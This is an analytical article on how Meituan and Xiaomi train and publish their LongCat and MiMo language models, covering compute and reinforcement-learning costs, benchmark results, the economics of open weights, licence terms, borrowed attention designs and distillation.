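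Both checks indicate that a few million hours is too low, but their estimates differ. If 50,000 910Cs processed 1 trillion tokens a day, they would run at only about 11% of their peak speed. Perhaps Meituan processed well over 1 trillion tokens a day, or the very long documents in its training data needed extra arithmetic that the simple rule leaves out. It may also have counted each die as a card, which would halve the size of the cluster. On paper, 50,000 910Cs are equivalent to about 30,000 Nvidia H100s, and 25,000 to about 15,000.

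Keeping such a cluster running is at least as hard as assembling it. When one chip or cable fails, the chips that depend on it have to wait. A faulty chip can also return wrong numbers without warning and spoil weeks of work. During Meituan's earlier 30-day pretraining of LongCat-Flash, the system was available 98.48% of the time without manual repairs, and the team made its calculations exactly repeatable so that it could spot wrong results. For LongCat-2.0, Meituan added automatic recovery and the ability to continue with fewer chips, and it reports cutting the daily failure rate by more than 70%. Changes to scheduling and memory use raised utilisation by half.

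Some independent evidence suggests that Huawei's machines can handle models this large. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes using them to further train every parameter in the DeepSeek-V4 models, including the bottlenecks and the slow low-level routines that the team had to rewrite. That project started with weights DeepSeek had already trained, whereas Meituan says it started from random weights, a stronger claim still supported only by Meituan's own account.

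Xiaomi probably trained its models on Nvidia chips. Its technical report mentions GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, and training in FP8, an eight-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported since the H100. The finished V2.5-Pro, however, worked on hardware from seven other chip suppliers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Amazon, on the day it came out.

### Reinforcement learning and what it costs

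A pretrained model can continue any text plausibly, but it is unreliable at long jobs such as repairing a program. Reinforcement learning improves it by practice. The developer sets a task with a checkable result, lets the model attempt it several times and grades each attempt. It then adjusts the weights so that the choices in the better attempts become more probable. In a common version of the method, the adjustment for one attempt is proportional to

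$$(R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{attempt})$$

where *R* is the attempt's grade, *R̄* is the average grade of all attempts at the same task, and the last term is the direction in which the weights *θ* must move to make that attempt more likely. Suppose that 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, with a grade of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success pushes the weights towards itself with a strength of 0.75, and each failure pushes them away with a strength of 0.25.

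Xiaomi published unusually specific figures for its reinforcement learning when it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller V2.6-Flash in September 2026, a release covered in TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). According to Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026), each round of training began with 1,568 tasks and 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Thirty rounds produced about 750,000 attempts in under six days. The average attempt was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, about the length of a novel, because the model was using tools to work through entire jobs and correcting its own mistakes.

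Xiaomi puts the cost of this stage at about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash, or roughly $3.50 and $1.13 per attempt. For Pro, 43.8% of the cost went to producing the attempts, 43.5% to adjusting the weights, and 12.7% to grading the attempts, so faster text generation saves a significant amount of money.

A single grade gives very little information about an attempt that is 100,000 tokens long, so Xiaomi added a method that provides more feedback when it trained MiMo-V2-Flash. It first trained several specialist versions of the model, each strong in one area. The general model then wrote its own answers, and the specialists rated every token, in addition to the usual grade for the result. This is a form of distillation, with the company's own models as the teachers. According to its launch statement, Meituan used the same method for LongCat-2.0, with specialists in agent work,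 reasoning and conversation.

Meituan had tried something similar in 2025 for a reasoning version of LongCat-Flash. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes training separately for science, code and agent tasks, then merging the resulting models into one. The model's attempts at problems take very different lengths of time, and a system that waits for the slowest leaves most of its chips idle. Meituan's system ran attempts and weight updates without making them wait for each other, and it was more than three times as fast as a system that synchronized them.

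The $2.62 million does not include pretraining, which usually costs more. Xiaomi has not published that cost for Pro, but V2.5-Pro's 42 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens allow a rough estimate. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining needed about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second. At a third of that speed and an assumed $2 per chip-hour, pretraining would cost about $11 million, four times as much as the reinforcement learning. Training in FP8 could cost much less. At the same assumed price, LongCat-2.0's 42 million accelerator-hours would cost $84 million, although a 910C presumably rents for less than an H100.

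Even these larger sums cover only the successful run. They exclude failed runs, smaller models trained to test ideas, such as Xiaomi's attention experiments, salaries, and the work of building 1,568 gradable tasks for every round. Xiaomi plans to spend 60 billion yuan, or nearly $9 billion, on AI over three years. Part of that will go on phones and cars, but the $2.62 million figure for MiMo-V2.6-Pro is less than a thousandth of one year's share. A company would need a research team, a cluster and a good pretrained model to produce MiMo-V2.6-Pro for that amount.

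### In-house scores and outside tests

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 looked close to the best closed models at programming. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests a model's ability to make substantial changes to real software, it scored 59.5, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* adds that LongCat-2.0 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on that benchmark, and trailed the Google and OpenAI models on science, mathematics and following instructions. Udinmwen reports that Meituan acknowledged being behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

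Meituan published the weights on 6 July. It had reported a score of 88.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, but Artificial Analysis measured 78.0%, according to LLMBase, a site that republishes its results. The gap of about 22 questions is too large to put down to luck, although the testers may have used different settings. LongCat-2.0 scored 33.5 overall on the Intelligence Index. In mid-June the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had scored 51 on the version current at the time, so LongCat-2.0 was probably far behind the best open models as well as the closed ones. Opper's *LongCat 2.0* page later listed it at 19.7, in 186th place out of 633 models. Its coding and GPQA scores had not changed, so most of that fall presumably reflects a change in the index.

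Programmers seem to have liked LongCat-2.0 more than the index would suggest. Before the launch, Meituan offered the model anonymously on OpenRouter as "Owl Alpha", and it became one of the three most-used models there. xyzlabs considers this better evidence than any benchmark, arguing that developers were paying for what they used. But LLMBase listed the model's price as free, and a free model that is decent at coding will attract plenty of use. Its popularity therefore shows that developers found it worth using, but not that it matched Claude.

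Xiaomi does much better in outside tests. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiMo-V2-Flash 41 points and the larger MiMo-V2-Pro 49. Xiaomi had also tested V2-Pro anonymously, as "Hunter Alpha", and at first did not release the weights. V2.5-Pro, which tied for first place among open-weight models in April, was six points behind GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on a set of research-level physics problems, where V2.5-Pro and the two other leading open models scored between 4% and 12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%, according to Artificial Analysis.

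V2.6-Pro took first place outright in September with 46 points, ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Pro at 36 and level with Grok 4.7, a closed model that xAI released the same day. That score cannot be compared with V2.5-Pro's 54 in April or Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 in late November, because the index changed between these scores. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* page shows V2.5-Pro at only 26 on a later version of the index.

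Xiaomi's lead in September came partly from timing, since the top open-weight model changes every few months. But three successive MiMo releases did well in tests run by others, and the second and third were at or near the top. That is a stronger record than Meituan's, even though LongCat-2.0 is the larger model and the more impressive engineering achievement.

### Ant, Tencent and Xiaohongshu

Other Chinese companies have followed a similar route at different scales. Ant Group, the payments company, has matched Xiaomi's scale with Ling-2.6-1T, which has a trillion parameters. Its Ling-1T, released in October 2025, was the same size and activated about 50 billion parameters for each token. Tencent started earlier, publishing Hunyuan-Large, with 389 billion parameters and 52 billion active, in November 2024. Its Hy3 continues that line. Xiaohongshu, the social media company, has built much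 smaller models. Its main language model, dots.llm1, came out in June 2025 with 142 billion parameters and 14 billion active. Developers know the company best for a text-recognition model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

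## Why companies with other businesses give their models away

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheap petrol, for example, helps sell cars. AI models are complements to phones with built-in assistants and to delivery apps that take orders by voice, so Xiaomi and Meituan gain when models get cheaper, no matter who makes them. A specialist lab stands to lose, because it sells access to its models.

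### When publishing pays

A company that has finished training a model can keep the weights and sell access, or it can publish them. Publishing pays if

$$\Delta\Pi > R$$

where *R* is the profit the company gives up, mostly from customers who now run the model themselves or buy access from another host, and ΔΠ is the extra profit that publishing brings to the rest of its business. Training costs appear on neither side, because the company has already paid them. Publishing can therefore be the right decision even if building the model was a mistake.

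Xiaomi earns nearly all its money from devices, cars and services, so its *R* is small. For a specialist lab, *R* could be the whole business, but only if customers would have paid for the closed model. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed. Webster and Xu write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the model got so little traction that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Moonshot also has too few chips to serve everyone who wants its models, and it had to pause new sign-ups after launching Kimi K3. Giving the weights to customers it couldn't serve doesn't reduce its sales.

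*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) analyzes this trade-off more fully. When a company publishes a model, outsiders improve it, and the company benefits more from their work if it owns a larger share of the products that could use the model. A small firm with few such products does better by selling access. A firm that owns nearly all of them gains little from outsiders, because its own engineers can do the work. Firms in between are the most likely to publish, and Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies fall in this middle group, because language models have so many uses.

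Habibi's data on major releases fit parts of the theory. A model that beat the best existing open model by 10 points on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish their models than other for-profit developers. The data predate MiMo and LongCat.

Complements don't fully explain why Xiaomi and Meituan released their models. Someone who buys a Xiaomi phone gets MiMo whether or not the weights are on Hugging Face. DeepSeek and Alibaba were already giving good models away before Meituan released LongCat, so that release could have lowered prices only slightly. Publishing must also help the main business in less direct ways. Dao Insights' *Xiaomi launches its first open sourced reasoning LLM* (2025) describes one. Outside developers can build assistants on the open MiMo and run them on Xiaomi's home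 devices and cars, which gives people another reason to buy the devices.

### What Xiaomi's AI budget costs per phone

Xiaomi plans to spend 60 billion yuan on AI over three years, and it shipped 165.2 million phones in 2025. If phones alone paid for the plan, each would have to contribute

$$\frac{60\ \text{billion}}{3 \times 165.2\ \text{million}} \approx 121\ \text{yuan}$$

or about $18. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Xiaomi phone sold for 1,486 yuan with a gross margin of 9.2%, according to Infocom (2026). That is about 137 yuan of gross profit per phone, so AI would take nearly nine-tenths of it and leave 16 yuan for shops, advertising and all other research.

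The AI plan has become harder to pay for with phone profits this year because memory chips are expensive and Xiaomi is selling fewer cheap phones. City News Service's *Xiaomi Q3 Profit Drops on Slower Smartphone, Auto Sales* puts third-quarter shipments at 31 million, down 29% from a year earlier. At that rate Xiaomi would ship about 123 million phones a year, and the plan would cost 163 yuan per phone, more than the gross profit on each. To earn back 20 billion yuan a year through extra phone sales, Xiaomi would have to sell about 146 million more phones annually, more than doubling its current sales.

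Phones don't have to pay for all of Xiaomi's AI spending, however. The 60 billion yuan covers far more than MiMo. Xiaomi's finance chief, Lin Shiwei, said this year's 16 billion yuan of AI spending was going towards both basic models and the company's phones, cars and home devices, according to am730's *小米總裁盧偉冰：料記憶體晶片價格於短期內仍然高企 經營利潤或因而承壓* (2026). Xiaomi also has 1.2 billion connected devices in use, apart from phones and tablets, and an internet-services business with quarterly revenue of 9.5 billion yuan. Averaged over three years, the plan costs 5 billion yuan a quarter, which is less than 5% of Xiaomi's third-quarter revenue but slightly more than its adjusted net profit of 4.9 billion.

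Publishing a model needs much less justification than building one. If publishing MiMo raised phone sales by 1%, Xiaomi would sell about 1.2 million more phones a year and earn about 168 million yuan ($25 million) in extra gross profit. Publishing would then be justified if keeping MiMo closed would have earned Xiaomi less than $25 million more. Nobody has shown that publishing MiMo raises phone sales, but there is also no sign that Xiaomi could have earned large sums from a closed version.

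On 27 May 2026 Xiaomi permanently cut its prices for the MiMo-V2.5 models by as much as 99%, which left it with less to lose by giving them away. Outside China, V2.5-Pro now cost $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, according to Tech Buzz China. The previous model, V2-Pro, had launched two months earlier at $1 and $3. The 99% cut probably applies to cached input (text the model has already processed), for which Xiaomi's Chinese price fell to 0.025 yuan per million tokens.

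Xiaomi may have priced this way because cheap models make its devices more attractive, or it may simply have been matching DeepSeek, which had just announced a permanent price cut of its own. In August the two companies' interests looked less alike. DeepSeek raised the peak price of V4-Pro's output from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). On the same day, it published new weights for the model under the MIT licence.

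It makes sense for DeepSeek to charge high prices while giving away its weights if other hosts can't run the model as cheaply. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said they couldn't, according to leaked notes from an investor meeting. Z.ai also raised its prices, by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use of its service still grew by 400%. Specialist labs can therefore use free weights to advertise their own service, but only while customers prefer the original host. However, DeepSeek's price rise gave other hosts more room to undercut it.

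### Independence, attention and outside help

The best-documented reason for a phone maker to build its own model is to avoid depending on someone else's. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said in June 2026 that without an in-house model the company could not fully control how its products differ from other companies'. Meituan has an even stronger reason, because running its ordering assistants on Qwen would make it depend on Alibaba, which competes with it in food delivery.

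Wanting independence from suppliers explains why these companies build models but not why they publish them, since Xiaomi would be just as independent if it kept MiMo private. Publishing does help if it weakens the suppliers, and a good open model limits what any seller can charge. Earlier research that Habibi reviews found that companies sometimes cooperate on open software to avoid paying a powerful seller.

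Reaching overseas customers is a better reason to publish weights. Webster and Xu note that some users won't send sensitive data to systems that a Chinese company controls. Those users can run open weights on their own machines or buy access from an American host. This matters a lot to Moonshot, which sells to programmers abroad, and perhaps to Xiaomi, which sells phones in most of the world. It matters less to Meituan, whose foreign business is mainly food delivery in Hong Kong, the Middle East and Brazil.

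Publishing also attracts attention. Few people in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began to use its open models. Its Kimi K3 model reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, soon after a fatal accident involving one of its cars had drawn scrutiny to its driver-assistance system. Dao Insights credits the model with a 4.74% one-day rise in Xiaomi's shares. A single day's share price is weak evidence, and the effect of one release fades when a new open model comes out every few weeks.

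There is even less evidence that open releases help companies recruit. Researchers like to work where they can publish, and earlier studies describe open releases as a way for firms to show their technical skill. Xiaomi's best-known recruit, Luo Fuli, came from DeepSeek, which publishes nearly everything, but her reported pay may be enough to explain why she joined Xiaomi.

Some companies hope that outsiders will improve what they release. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) quotes a 2024 industry statement that a company can more easily fit other companies' new ideas into its own products once they build on its software. Habibi found evidence that outsiders do build on released models, since language-model researchers became more active after Meta released Llama. Xiaomi gave a similar reason for releasing MiMo-V2.5, saying it hoped to contribute to the "developer ecosystem".

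Latecomers may see little of this benefit. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes a market so crowded that only the most successful open models get any adoption, and where many users never replace a model that already works. Research on Chinese models centres on Qwen, as research on open models once centred on Llama. Xiaomi has enough users to expect some help from outsiders, but few people use Bilibili's models, so it can expect almost none.

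The Chinese government encourages open models. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that its support has contributed substantially to the models' success but is not the only cause, and they warn that the support may not continue. China's main targets for this industry concern how many devices and agents use AI, and a company can meet them without releasing its models openly.

### When companies change their minds

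A company that publishes its models because it has little to lose may stop once it has more to lose. Xiaomi did the opposite. It offered MiMo-V2-Pro only through its own service in March 2026, then published the stronger V2.5-Pro under the MIT licence a month later. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) put the earlier model one point behind Z.ai's GLM-5, which was open. Xiaomi therefore had no lead in quality to charge for, although its model was cheaper to run.

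When Meta released Llama, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not expect large revenue from the model soon and wanted to build the technology into every Meta product. His reasoning was almost the same as Xiaomi's. Meta now keeps its strongest models closed, even though it still earns its money from advertising and still has those products. Complementary products therefore can't explain the change. Habibi found that companies were less likely to publish a model that was well ahead of the best open one, which suggests one possible reason.

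In 2023 Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission to use its first Qwen model. It later put many models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence to win users. In 2026 it became more restrictive, keeping the larger Qwen 4 closed, though the small Qwen 3.8 model still has an Apache licence. Small open models bring in developers who may later pay for the larger ones.

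MiniMax loosened its licence terms within two months. Its April licence for the M2.7 model banned commercial use without written permission. Developers complained, and the licence for the next model, M3, allowed commercial use and required a separate licence only for products with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Z.ai loosened its terms over several years. It limited its first model to non-commercial research, then required companies to register, and now publishes its main models under the MIT licence.

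### What the licences say

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets almost anyone use the model for nothing but makes large hosting providers negotiate. Here are its main terms beside those of the MIT licence, which Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.5:

| Use | MIT | Kimi K3 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading, changing or further training the model | Free | Free for most users |
| Running it inside a company | Free | Free |
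| Building it into a product for end users | Free | Free, but very large companies must display the model's name |
| Selling access to the model itself | Free | Needs a separate agreement if the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million a year |
| Main condition for everyone | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Keep the notice and observe the limits above |

The rule on selling access covers any business that gives outsiders meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. A company that only forwards requests to another host is exempt. The display rule uses the same thresholds as Kimi K2's licence.

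The $20 million threshold applies to a hosting company's total revenue, not just its revenue from Kimi. As Huxiu points out, a start-up that earns $19 million, all from selling access to models, owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with billions in revenue needs an agreement before it serves its first Kimi customer. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models earns more than that.

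Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold, $50 million, but covers more kinds of business. It also applies to "AI work assistants", mainly coding and office tools, and lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. It exempts translation and shopping tools. So a rival can build almost anything on Alibaba's best open weights except a product like Alibaba's own. In late August Alibaba went further with an experimental model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, requiring every company in these two lines of business to get permission, regardless of revenue.

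These clauses show fairly clearly what each company wants to protect. Moonshot and Alibaba both sell access to models, and both restrict competitors who do the same. Xiaomi makes most of its money elsewhere and lets anyone sell MiMo-V2.5. DeepSeek and Z.ai are exceptions: they sell access but use the MIT license, and have chosen to compete with other hosts on price and quality.

So far the restrictions have led to more negotiations than income. Moonshot asks hosts for up to 30% of the revenue from its model, according to a source in The Indian Express' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*, and the American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement. Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August. Few companies in China are large enough for the clauses to matter. Even SiliconFlow, the country's biggest independent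 hosting provider, had total revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. A contract with Moonshot also carries a risk that using an MIT-licensed model avoids, because the US government can ban a business deal more easily than a download.

### The missing revenue

Neither Xiaomi nor Meituan has published figures showing whether its models pay off financially. Xiaomi has not disclosed MiMo's revenue, how many paying customers stay, or how many of its device owners use the model. Meituan has not said how many merchants use tools based on LongCat, or how much it has saved on customer service and dispatch. Even supporters of open models doubt that releases can pay for themselves. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, quoted in Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, considers an open model a strong way to win users but not a complete business. Jeffrey Ding, who studies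 US–China competition in AI, told Herald Business that Chinese companies chose openness as a challenger's tactic and that their final goal is revenue.

Xiaomi's latest results make AI look like a cost. Its net profit in the third quarter fell 68% from a year earlier, to 3.9 billion yuan. The division that contains cars, AI and other new ventures lost 3.4 billion yuan. UA.News' *Xiaomi’s adjusted net profit falls 56.8% in Q3* put the division's profit a year earlier at $104 million. The loss grew from the previous quarter, which Lu Weibing attributed mainly to AI spending. Lin said that use of MiMo and AI-related income were both rising, but gave no figure for the income. The division's revenue from sources other than cars was 1.2 billion yuan. If that includes MiMo's sales, they cover less than a third of this year's AI spending, which averages 4 billion yuan a quarter.

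Meituan's finances are recovering from a price war in food delivery, which began after the online retailer JD.com entered the market in early 2025. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results* (2026), for the first half of the year, implies that its core business had an operating margin of about 21% in the first quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 the margin was 7.3%, down from 7.9% in the second. The company made a net profit of 2.07 billion yuan after a loss of 18.6 billion a year earlier, but its adjusted profit of 1.85 billion was below forecasts, according to etnet's *美團* (2026).

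AI is adding to Meituan's costs while its margin is low, though it did not cause the margin to fall. Research and development spending rose 11.3% from a year earlier to 7.72 billion yuan in the third quarter, and UDN's *外賣大戰降溫 美團Q3轉虧為盈* reports that Meituan attributed the rise to AI. JPMorgan cut its forecast of Meituan's 2027 earnings per share by 36%, partly because it expects more AI spending.

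Meituan's largest visible gain from AI has come from investing in other companies that develop models. In the second quarter, a group of investments that includes its stake in Z.ai rose in value by 22.2 billion yuan, ten times Meituan's profit for the quarter. Meituan did not count the gain in its profit and may not have sold any of the investments. Because it owns part of a specialist lab whose product competes with its own LongCat, Meituan has less reason to want the price of models to collapse than the theory of complements suggests.

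Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, told analysts in November that next year's capital spending on AI would be lower than this year's because the company had already ordered some of the computing power it needs. ITHome reports that Wang expects savings from AI to cover the added spending gradually over the medium to long term.

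## What developers take from one another

A company that trains a large model has to pay for its own chips and electricity, but it can get much of the rest from competitors. It can read how they built their models, download their weights, or train on their models' answers. Between them, Meituan and Xiaomi have done all three.

### DeepSeek's attention designs at Meituan

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes into the result. The computer keeps the old keys and values in memory to avoid recalculating them. Large models do this in dozens of parallel sets, called heads, in every layer, so the saved keys and values take up a lot of memory when the text is long.

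In May 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory needed to store keys and values. The model compresses the keys and values of all the attention heads into one short list and stores little else, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. It learns the compression during training. Older methods, which saved memory by using fewer sets of keys and values, performed worse than ordinary attention, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

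Meituan used a modified version in LongCat-Flash, 16 months after V2. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LongCat Sparse Attention* that the model has 56 attention layers and 64 heads, and stores a compressed list of 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. A text of 131,072 tokens (the usual meaning of "128K") therefore takes up about 8.5 gigabytes. Without compression, the keys alone would take up about 120 gigabytes.

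Meituan had to modify the design to make it work well at its scale. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, the compression leaves some of the model's internal numbers spread much more widely than others, which can make training unstable as models grow. Meituan added two correction factors. It also trained a half-size model first and expanded it into the full one.

Compression makes each stored entry smaller, but the computer still compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. DeepSeek tackled this in September 2025 with sparse attention, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes in detail. A small extra component, the indexer, gives each earlier token *s* a rough score for its relevance to the current token *t*:

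$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\max(0,\; q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

Here *q* and *k* are shortened queries and keys, *j* numbers the indexer's heads, and *w* is each head's weight. The full attention calculation then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a 131,072-token text. The indexer still scores every token, but it has fewer heads than the main attention and uses less precise arithmetic.

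DeepSeek added sparse attention to its finished V3.1 model instead of training a new one. It trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion so that it could adapt. Together, these were about a twentieth of the tokens Meituan used to pretrain LongCat-Flash. The converted model scored about as well as the original.

Zan and colleagues on Meituan's LongCat team found two weaknesses when they ran DeepSeek's design on their own chips. The 2,048 chosen tokens lie scattered around the memory, and fetching them one at a time reached only about 4.5% of the memory's top speed. The indexer also takes a larger share of a layer's time as texts get longer, rising from 26% at 4,000 tokens to 90% at a million.

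To reduce scattered reads, Meituan reserved half of the 2,048 places for the first 16 tokens of the text and the most recent 1,024, which the computer can fetch in blocks. Meituan measured that these tokens already received about 83% of the attention. Core attention ran 1.2 to 1.9 times faster in the forward pass of training and 1.5 to 1.7 times faster in the backward pass, which computes corrections to the weights. Reserving three-quarters of the places made the model noticeably worse at finding a line in a long document.

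Neighbouring layers tend to need similar tokens, so Meituan ran the indexer once for every two layers, which halved the indexer's work. When the second layer reused the first layer's choices without any training for this, the model found the right line in a 128K text only 70% of the time. Training the shared indexer to serve both layers raised this to 96%. With four layers sharing one indexer, accuracy was 82% even with that training.

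For very long texts, Meituan divides the text into pages of 128 tokens, gives each page a rough score, and then scores individual tokens only in the 1,024 highest-scoring pages. This method needs no extra training. It is slower than the plain indexer for texts under about 200,000 tokens, but 4.1 times faster at a million tokens.

With all these changes, the smaller LongCat model starts answering 1.4 to 3.6 times sooner than with DeepSeek's design and then generates text 1.25 to 1.4 times faster. It averaged 59.0 on a set of long-text tests, effectively the same as with DeepSeek's sparse attention (58.6) or full attention (58.5). Meituan made these measurements itself, but it published the model, so others can check them.

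LongCat-2.0 used sparse attention in June 2026, nine months after DeepSeek first published the design. DeepSeek has meanwhile changed its own version. Its V4-Flash model picks 512 tokens instead of 2,048 in 21 layers and reads a heavily compressed copy of the text in 20 others, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

Anyone can use published methods, including companies that publish nothing. Z.ai uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5. In March, *IndexCache* (2026) proposed sharing an indexer between layers, and Zan and colleagues say they learned of it only after putting their own version into production. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) reports adding DeepSeek's indexer to four of Meta's Llama 3 models. OpenAI or Google could do the same in a closed model, and outsiders would probably never find out.

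A similar exchange seems to have happened with mixture-of-experts designs. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes how DeepSeek split the experts into many small ones and added shared experts that handle every token. Alibaba's Qwen3 has the small experts but not the shared ones. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B also has many experts, using four of its 128 for each token. Similar designs don't prove borrowing, though, and Li's survey is a secondary source.

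### Xiaomi's use of Alibaba's weights

Developers who download a model's weights get the results of its training, while those who use only a published method still have to train a model. On 30 November 2026 Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Lens-0, a 4-billion-parameter model that finds objects in an image from a spoken or written description and traces their outlines. Xiaomi trains its own MiMo models from scratch, but it built this one on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

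According to ITHome, Xiaomi added a special token that stands for an outline and a small decoder that works out which pixels belong inside it. Together they have under 80 million parameters, less than 2% of the model's total. Many systems of this kind add a second image model to trace outlines, but Xiaomi trained the part of Qwen that already processed images to do this as well.

ChinaZ reports these gains over the base model:

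| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Xiaomi-Lens-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object, with at least half overlap | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| Counting objects (CountQA) | 43.8% | 50.6% |
| Questions about real-world images (MME-RealWorld-CN) | 60.3% | 67.5% |
| Fine detail in very large images (HR-Bench8K) | 75.6% | 80.6% |

Object location improved much more, by 15.5 to 16.8 percentage points, when the model's box had to overlap the correct one by 95%. The model's outlines overlapped the correct ones by 81.4% on average, against 78.6% for Qwen3-VL-Seg-4B, a model of the same size. The gains on counting and fine detail are more surprising, because the model answers those tests in words. Learning to trace objects apparently improved the model's vision. Xiaomi reported all of these figures, and the rival models had 4 to 9 billion parameters.

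Xiaomi still had to design the decoder, find suitable training images, and train the model in two stages. The company already uses an adapted version in its phones. A user can, for example, drag an on-screen ball to a shop in a list and say what to do with that shop. The phone sends a screenshot, the ball's position and the spoken request to Xiaomi's servers, where the model works out which item the user means.

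This route costs little, but the base model limits how capable the result can be. Lens-0 starts from Qwen's general ability, and gaining a few points on vision tests does not bring a 4-billion-parameter model near the frontier. Its base was also a generation old, since Alibaba had released Qwen 3.8 by then. A larger base allows for a more capable model. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, for example, built its own model on Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2.5. Xiaomi published the weights and training code for Lens-0, so Alibaba can use the improvements in its own models.

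### Training on another model's answers

Distillation doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing software. It collects thousands of repair tasks, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and records the answers. If possible it also records the teacher's intermediate reasoning, which is often more useful than the final answer. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the repaired programs. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, by reducing

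$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the task, *yₜ* is the teacher's *t*-th token, and *p* is the probability that the student, with weights *θ*, gives to that token. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3, so training mostly changes the student where its answers differ from the teacher's.

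Strictly speaking, distillation trains a student model on the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token it chose. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so they learn less from each answer. But they can still use the teacher in other ways. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean training data or to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. This kind of grading is useful for tasks that no simple program can check, such as translating a large codebase into another programming language.

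DeepSeek's own experiments show how much can pass this way. It trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's answers, about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results on two sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, the set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
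|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student trailed R1 by only 4.5 points on MATH, the easier mathematics set, but by more than 20 points on AIME and GPQA. On GPQA, where each question has four choices, the smallest student scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The parameter column makes the students look closer in size to R1 than they are, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

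Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and a given MATH score more than a hundredfold. It considers the smaller saving closer to what a developer would get across a wide range of skills. As another rough guide, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

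### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 40 to 100 times what DeepSeek used to train its distilled Qwen models, but at most 1.5% of the 27 trillion tokens that Xiaomi used to pretrain MiMo-V2.5-Pro. So answers from Claude could have greatly improved the later stages of training but could not have replaced pretraining.

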